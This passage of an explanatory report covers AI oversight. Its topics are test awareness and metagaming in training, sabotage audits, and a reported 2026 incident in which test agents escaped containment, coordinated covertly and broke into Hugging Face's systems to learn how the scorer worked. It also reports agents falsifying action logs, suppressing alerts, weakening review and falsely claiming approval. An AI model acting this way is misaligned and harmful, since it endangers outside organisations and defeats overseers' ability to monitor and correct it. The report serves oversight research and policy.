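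The audit also relied on knowledge of how the developer works. On most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, the sabotaging models were hard to distinguish from the harmless ones, so the auditor had to create realistic examples of the company's internal work. An outside examiner unfamiliar with that work would probably do worse. An audit just before public release would also come after any sabotage the model had already carried out inside the company.

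Google DeepMind has since built a similar automated audit. *Gram* (2026) describes 17 simulated situations that give a coding or research agent some incentive for sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs, often because they were overeager to complete the task or play a role. These were ordinary models with no planted sabotage, so the result is more realistic than Anthropic's. But because nobody knew in advance what there was to find, the result cannot show how much the audit missed.

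### How test awareness changes during training

Whether a model recognises a test may depend on when in its training it is examined. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British nonprofit that looks for hidden misbehaviour in models, published a joint study of scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while concealing them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut covert actions by the o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that someone might be testing them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

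Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a portion of o3's training that came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's abilities. During that portion, the share of alignment-test responses in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, though the training had included no such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero throughout.

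A single test of the released o3 could have detected awareness but not its source, because the model had by then been through both ability training and safety training, and either could have been responsible. The checkpoints show roughly when the increase happened and that it began before the safety training, so safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors that are not part of the situation described to the model. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, 54.9 per cent of responses late in the ability training contained such reasoning, and the model misbehaved in 95.2 per cent. In the released version the figures were 2.7 and 0.7 per cent. An examiner with only the released model would have seen almost no misbehaviour and no sign of the earlier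 problem. An examiner who also had the checkpoint from late in the ability training would at least know to ask why the figures fell. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether later training gave the model better reasons for behaving well or taught it to leave its metagaming unwritten.

Other tests did not follow this pattern. On an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly changed between late ability training and release, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test where a high score would supposedly stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. A test at release would have caught that misbehaviour but would not have shown that it was increasing.

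The rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent may show only that o3 became more likely to mention a suspicion of being tested, not that it became better at recognising tests. When researchers asked it afterwards to tell real situations from tests, it did not do significantly better as this training went on. The measurement also depends on understanding what o3 writes, and o3's vocabulary drifted. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to an imagined overseer, which people noticed only after extensive manual reading. Later OpenAI training runs also showed increased metagaming, so the effect is not unique to o3, but the exact figures come from one part of one run.

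### Tracing the change to the data

The closest thing to a comparison with and without training data is a study of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer published checkpoints from every stage of training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the checkpoints the same 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests, and collected eight responses to each. At the end of pre-training, about 1.2 per cent of the model's chains of reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher after the model had learned to copy example answers. It fell sharply when the developer trained the model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones, then rose by about half on average during reinforcement learning.

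For the first two of these changes, the researchers could look at the data. On safety prompts used in both stages, 21 per cent of the example answers mentioned a possible test, so the model had probably learned the habit by copying them. The preferred answers mentioned one 8 per cent of the time and the rejected answers 1.6 per cent. Training towards the preferred answers reduced awareness, probably because 8 per cent was still well below the rate in the answers the model had copied earlier. The researchers needed both the checkpoints and the data to work this out, since somebody who read only the data might have predicted an increase.

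Because the developer had not released the model's attempts from reinforcement learning, Bharadwaj and Kirk could show that awareness rose during that stage but not why. They are also unsure whether their findings apply to the leading companies' models, whose training is quite different.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that outsiders should examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's record of its own interventions. The record matters because a developer that sees alarming reasoning in a model may train the model on reasoning that looks better. Doing that once may be sensible, but after many rounds it is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards. It also has an interest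 in the answer, because it intends to carry out such assessments itself.

Regardless of that answer, overseeing development has a practical advantage because assessors can study checkpoints while training continues, whereas testing the final model delays its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model and got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary.

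### Doubts about the tests themselves

Test awareness seems to distort results only slightly today. Bharadwaj and Kirk describe earlier work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which open models mentioned a possible test in about 3 to 6 per cent of responses and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when they did. Even at the top of both ranges, test awareness would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point. The true effect may be smaller, because the requests that make a model suspect a test are often ones it would refuse anyway. If half of all responses showed awareness and the 18-point gap remained, the distortion would be nine points.

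Awareness that a model does not put into words is harder to assess. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour mixed, but cites an experiment in which training on documents about test design made models score as safer without mentioning that they were being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring only a model's output misses such cases. Some evidence comes from inside the network. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some features associated with fake or suspicious content became more prominent during the alignment training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

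Some critics think the whole field has weak foundations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a critique that the AI Security Institute published in July 2025. The institute found that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and overstated their results. It compared them to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' use of signs. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that researchers should do more than find a prompt that produces bad behaviour. He said they should also establish how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and by what mechanism. Others replied that the criticisms do not apply to every study, as the institute had acknowledged, and that deliberately extreme tests help to identify real dangers.

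Anthropic's saboteur audit holds up fairly well against this critique because it had harmless controls, a blind auditor and a known answer. Its weaknesses are that it involved only five models and one auditor, who works for the company whose methods he was testing. The o3 study also had a useful control. The researchers ran one version of a test in which a high score would supposedly stop deployment and another in which a low score would. Awareness increased significantly during training only in the first version, which makes it less likely that the model had merely become wordier. The critique is stronger against claims about what models intend, which none of these experiments measured directly.

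Evaluators disagree about how much the tests still reveal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

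## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In the experiments described so far, the worst likely outcome was a wrong verdict on a model. But OpenAI's agents did real harm during a test in July 2026 by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and datasets.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model to decide which safeguards the model needs. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. It relied on a sealed environment to contain the agents, but they escaped.

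### From the first warning to disclosure

The first signs appeared about two months before the intrusion, while OpenAI was still training the model that later drove it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access |
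| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
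| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to intervene before 11 July, the earliest more than six weeks before the intrusion. The company accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the episode as a security fault, fixed it and let the tests restart.

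The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, so it was not about Hugging Face either. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role even later, perhaps from Hugging Face, which had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

### The models, the scale and the motive

An unreleased research model did most of the damage. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", but a week later the company said it had never intended to release the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without its usual safeguards.

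The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk works with Cotra at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They attributed about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to the research model and 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board quickly took part, although some declined and called it unethical in their written reasoning.

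OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It found no sign that they had accessed any customer content other than five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

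Both investigations concluded that the agents were trying to cheat, but they describe the aim slightly differently. OpenAI at first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the automatic scorer worked. Many could already produce a correct answer by cheating, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, meaning the agents attacked another company "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

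Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause, because agents that could neither finish nor give up kept looking for other ways to pass. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The agents' written reasoning was often explicit about cheating, and where they tried to hide it, the investigators found that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. This doesn't quite fit the treacherous turn that Bostrom described, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Cheating on their own tests also doesn't fully explain what the agents did, because some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group, and others dropped their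 doubts when another agent told them to go ahead.

### What each safeguard could have caught

An examination at release would have come too late, and the research model would never have had one because OpenAI did not plan to release it. An examiner who tested only the customer version of GPT-5.6 Sol might have found very little. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they suggest that an examiner would have to remove the protections to see the behaviour clearly. OpenAI had removed them when the agents escaped, and the same test would have been no safer just before release.

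The training records contained much better evidence. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed parts of the system outside their tasks. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. Reinforcement learning had rewarded some of this behaviour. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. Someone who read these records in June could have seen the habit forming and found a reason for it, though this would have been harder than in August, when OpenAI knew what to search for among millions of attempts.

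OpenAI already had process oversight that might have helped. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning during many of the company's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour while it investigated, so the claim is a poor guide to how the monitors would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

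An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff received one, traced it to the right test, found the message board, and decided that the test could go on. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and told its responders to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than better detection would, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

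### Six days on site

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigate. The visit was planned for two days on its premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the initial data had gaps, which brought the total to six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

To read 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have to read about 72 a day, or one every seven minutes in an eight-hour day. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents and checked what they could by hand. OpenAI did not pay the investigators but gave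 them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later described their output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The investigators had no better option in the time available, but they were relying on one copy of a model to judge another, which is the weakness critics found in Drexler's plan for AI systems to monitor each other.

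Some of the evidence may also have been unreliable. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions. All the examples investigators found were small, obvious experiments, though subtler ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the investigators used different records. If agents can falsify records of their own work, oversight that relies on those records needs at least one copy that the agents cannot reach.

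The agreement with OpenAI restricted the investigation further. The investigators looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. Their findings about scale and motive are therefore fairly well supported, but they could not confirm OpenAI's account of what happened during training. METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.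 OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by outsiders.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

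These agents did not have to break out of their test environment, which was run by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did. The models then mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular that had given a Meta model internet access. The model was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

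Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* (The Brussels Times) reports that Google confirmed the incidents after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, and told journalists that it had detected them in July. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real.

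Irregular regards the cases at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as a single issue and told the four companies about it in late July, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. It would therefore be wrong to count them as separate confirmations of the same weakness. The OpenAI case in that group appears to be separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, which took place in a test that OpenAI ran itself. One supplier's mistake can affect several developers, and a supervisor who watches only a developer's own systems could easily miss it.

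Google does not consider its case a sign of misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Both companies have an interest in reaching these conclusions, though the false information given to Anthropic's models supports Anthropic's. Its explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well than the other two models, because in all four of its runs Opus 4.7 came to recognise that the system it was attacking was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it was not. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic takes this as a hint that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

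### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up profits from them and impose penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation. No court had ruled on the allegations when he filed the suit.

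OpenAI has itself reported some of the facts behind the suit: its agents attacked Hugging Face, its monitors did not run on the tests, and staff missed early signals. Whether this was unlawful is for the court to decide. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, whereas OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. If that is right, loss of control was not rare. But not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

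The state also alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. The complaint also cites an OpenAI report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had made extensive efforts to understand and correct its models' behaviour.

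### What the intrusion means for a takeoff

None of these incidents was a takeoff. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, not build a better model. Together they achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, but the attack itself did not make any model more capable, because OpenAI was testing the models rather than training them. The attack is not evidence that AI research has become self-reinforcing, or that a model would try to improve itself if it had the chance.

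The intrusion provides some evidence of how quickly a developer would notice trouble in a takeoff. Eight days passed between the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. At one research cycle a day, that is enough time for eight cycles. The behaviour also carried over from training to testing. The research model had trained while agents were using the first message board, and after OpenAI removed that board, the model's agents built another.

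Cotra, giving her own opinion in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Later failures could be quieter. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was the victim. As Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out, a model that helps develop its successor could do damage without touching anyone outside the company, for instance by altering a few experimental results or burying inconvenient ones. No other company would then be able to raise the alarm.

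## A proposed ban on self-improvement without human approval

Some scientists have proposed barring AI systems from altering their own successors unless a person approves first, because outsiders might never notice such changes.

### The Beijing red line

The proposal comes from the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. They agreed on a list of red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross. The one relevant to rapid self-improvement, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval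 and assistance". The others concern seeking power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these dangers.

Improvement here includes creating a new system of similar or greater ability, so an AI that trained its successor would break the rule even if it never changed itself. An AI that improved a separate, weaker system arguably would not, although later restatements of the rule cover this case by adding "or other AI systems".

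The words "able" and "assistance" make the rule stricter than it first appears. Instructing agents to ask permission isn't enough, because an agent that could ignore the instruction would still be "able" to improve itself. The developer would have to withhold the computing power or access that the agent needs. "Assistance" means that a person must help as well as agree. Read literally, the rule would forbid fully automated AI research even if a manager approved every step, but the scientists did not specify how much help is enough.

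To enforce the red lines, IDAIS wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met shared standards. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, but it has no legal force. The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, prioritized cyberattacks and biological misuse and treated loss of control as a further challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

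### Four minimum safeguards

The Beijing statement does not define what counts as approval. The Safe AI Forum, which hosted the Beijing meeting, later held a two-day workshop on the question for 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four safeguards that the group broadly agreed on.

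Developers should have two of the safeguards in place by the time AI agents automate most of their internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point when giving up the agents would reduce a developer's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If agents multiply what each employee produces, a developer reaches this point when the multiplier passes two. Anthropic's staff estimated their multiplier at about twelve, which would place the company well past that point. However, that estimate is weak evidence, so it remains uncertain whether the safeguards are already due, even with a precise definition.

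Staff should thoroughly understand how the developer trains and tests its systems and makes sure they are safe, even after agents take over most of this work. They might inspect training data and look for signs of sabotage in experimental code. They should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. This safeguard addresses a takeoff in which agents corrupt their successors, for example by planting harmful goals in the training data they write or by falsifying safety experiments. Clymer and colleagues don't say how to test whether staff understand the work thoroughly, so a developer and its critics could easily disagree about whether they do.

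**Detecting misuse of computing power.** A developer should be able to tell if its agents are running unauthorised training or using large amounts of computation to find ways around its safety measures. It might limit the computation for each experiment and prepare a plan for shutting agents down. These measures are meant to catch a hidden self-improvement loop on the developer's own machines. Of the four safeguards, this comes closest to enforcing the red line, because training a large model takes a lot of computation, which is easier to measure than an agent's aims. But Clymer and colleagues do not say how much misuse counts as "egregious". A change that needs little computation, such as a new standing instruction for other agents, might also go undetected.

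The other two safeguards should be ready before agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little computation and little human help. "Rapidly" means within a year, for example, and "catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little human help" means help from no more than a handful of people with general technical skills. "Little computation" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, a limit so high that few organisations could reach it. Clymer and colleagues are very uncertain whether AI will ever cross this threshold. They propose no way to measure it because it is hard to predict whether a steady improvement will continue or fade.

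Clymer and colleagues propose that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. Governments might then test those models continuously, interview staff and acquire legal powers to intervene. The aim is to prevent a takeoff that the government learns about too late to respond. The proposal sets no deadline for disclosure and does not specify who decides that a risk is potentially catastrophic. Disclosure would be a large change, because outsiders now depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases for information about automated AI research, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. A government might still be unsure what to do with the information. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data and found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

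**Preventing theft and escape.** Security should be good enough to stop an AI system from copying its software out of the company, and to stop insiders and well-funded attackers from stealing it. Otherwise a takeoff could continue outside the company. An escaped copy might improve itself for months before it became dangerous, or a thief might use the software to build stronger systems without a large research staff. Clymer and colleagues expect this level of security to take years to achieve, and they do not specify how a developer would know it had reached that level. Such security also would not help if a developer published its model for anyone to download and modify.

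None of the four safeguards requires a person to approve an improvement. A developer could understand how its agents build each new generation, monitor its computers, inform the government and guard the software, yet still let a takeoff proceed. The safeguards would make a takeoff easier to notice and contain, and would give people a better chance of stopping it if they chose to. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one would not oblige a developer to pause.

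### Why a release examination cannot enforce the rule

Two models could have identical weights even if researchers approved each stage of one's training and agents trained the other without asking anyone. Testers could not tell the two apart, because approval leaves no trace in the finished model. The evidence of approval is in the developer's logs, permissions and records of who decided what.

An examiner could still test part of the rule, for example by putting a model in a sealed environment and seeing whether it can train a better version of itself. Failure would be reassuring if the model really tried. Success would not show that the model had broken the rule, or even that it could in practice, because that depends on what the developer lets it access, such as a network where it could start a training run.

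Examining the finished model also happens too late to prevent an unapproved improvement. If agents make an improvement without approval in March, refusing to release a model in June does not undo it. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the models that companies used in their own research.

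Enforcing the rule therefore requires overseeing development from the first experiments through internal use. Even this oversight would not cover a stolen model or one that other people modify after its release.

### Whether approval can keep pace

An obvious objection is that people cannot supervise research at machine speed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat it as an open question whether oversight can keep up and propose ways to measure this. Anthropic has since supplied a useful number. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers, among other things, how well it oversees its agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*

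Suppose each of the 30,000 agents makes 10 important changes a day, and a person can properly review 50 a day. Reviewing all 300,000 daily changes would then take 6,000 people. In an eight-hour day, each reviewer would have just under ten minutes per change, which is optimistic for anything complicated.

A developer could review a random sample of the changes instead. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every bad change they see and that each change is equally likely to be selected, independently of the others.

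| Share reviewed | Reviewers needed | Chance of catching one particular bad change | Chance of catching at least one of 100 bad changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 300 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 600 | 10% | Over 99.99% |
| 100% | 6,000 | 100% | 100% |

Randomly sampling 1 per cent of changes gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 bad changes (1 − 0.99^100). If an agent made one bad change every day, there would be about an even chance of missing all of them for 69 days. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that agents repeatedly make bad changes, but it is unlikely to stop any particular one. A single change can do damage, as in Roesner and Kohno's experiment, where later versions of a system inherited one insecure instruction.

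Reviewers also miss bad changes. One check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If reviewers recognised only a third of the bad changes they saw, reviewing a 1 per cent sample would give them about a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 bad changes.

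The assumption that each agent makes ten important changes a day matters more than any of this. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitors analysed over a billion agent decisions in August. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made more than 1,000 a day, and ten important changes would be about 1 per cent of them. Reviewing every decision at the same rate would take about 645,000 people.

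Anthropic does not attempt anything like this. A monitoring system checks each of its agents' actions before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious reach a person. Almost everything the agents do goes ahead without anyone seeing it, so this is not explicit human approval, though it may be a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour. Approving a 1 per cent sample of changes would have the same defect, because the other 99 per cent would go ahead unapproved.

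### Reviewing only high-stakes decisions

The simplest reply to the objection is that people don't need to approve all 300,000 changes a day. If 1 per cent were high-stakes, 60 people could review all of those. Reviewing a random 1 per cent would take the same staff, but they would see only about 1 per cent of the bad changes. If sorting changes by their stakes placed 90 per cent of the bad ones in the high-stakes group, the reviewers would see 90 per cent of them.

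The difficulty is that a person or program has to sort the changes before anyone has reviewed them. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express, in *When AI agents slip the leash*, that monitoring is likely to miss slow attempts that never look dramatic, as well as coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. An agent's access to tools can also expand gradually, without any single step looking high-stakes, until the agent does far more than anyone originally approved.

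The people who set the rules can also let oversight weaken over time. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to AI development. They warn that developers may accumulate exceptions to their permission rules, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision can seem reasonable at the time. The study relies on companies' public statements about their procedures, so it identifies ways that oversight could weaken but cannot show how often it does.

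A developer could also define high-stakes decisions as a few large ones, such as whether to start a major training run. A person would then have time to consider each one carefully. But at the assumed pace, agents would make 18 million important changes in two months of preparation, and the person approving the run would have to trust nearly all of them. The first of the four minimum safeguards would be most useful here, since an approval means little if the person giving it does not understand how the agents did the work.

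### Using AI reviewers

Using AI to review AI's work is the most practical way to handle the volume, because AI can read as fast as AI writes. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say AI monitors are already the main oversight of agents inside developers, and note that companies often build them from their own internal models. Such a monitor may share the faults of the agents it watches, as critics pointed out about Drexler's plan. Clymer and colleagues would accept AI's judgement of safety evidence only with compelling grounds for trusting it, and people would need to check those grounds.

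Monitoring may also be slow. Help Net Security reported in June that OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrived roughly 30 minutes later. In that time, 30,000 agents at the assumed pace would make about 6,000 additional important changes. Checking each action before it happens avoids the delay but costs more. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite Anthropic's finding that one kind of real-time filter can raise the cost of running a model by over 20 per cent. They add that people must still review what the software flags, and that cybersecurity analysts are already overwhelmed by thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

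Human reviewers who see only the difficult cases may not be very independent of the agents. An agent usually explains what it did and why when it submits code, and the Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that reviewers tend to accept that explanation. People also come to judge later work partly by the agents' own tests and documentation. If the agents consistently miss a certain kind of problem, the tests may come to miss it too.

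Agents sometimes interfere with review as well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to examine thousands of real coding sessions. The judge found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent of sessions from a public collection, but in none of the 3,671 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Any approval system would therefore need to get its record of each approval directly from the reviewer, rather than rely on an agent's claim to have permission.

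Software can also halt a system automatically when it changes too much. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small open model that repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks. The software measured how far the answers drifted and checked them against fixed rules. It recorded no violations in coding or mathematics but 170 in tasks about truthfulness, where the rules are harder to state exactly. This is only slight evidence about a takeoff, since the model was improving its answers and did not build a successor. The results also need to be treated with caution because the paper gives the share of tasks that settled within the time limit as 27.5 per cent in one passage and 91.5 per cent in another.

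### Slowing the work

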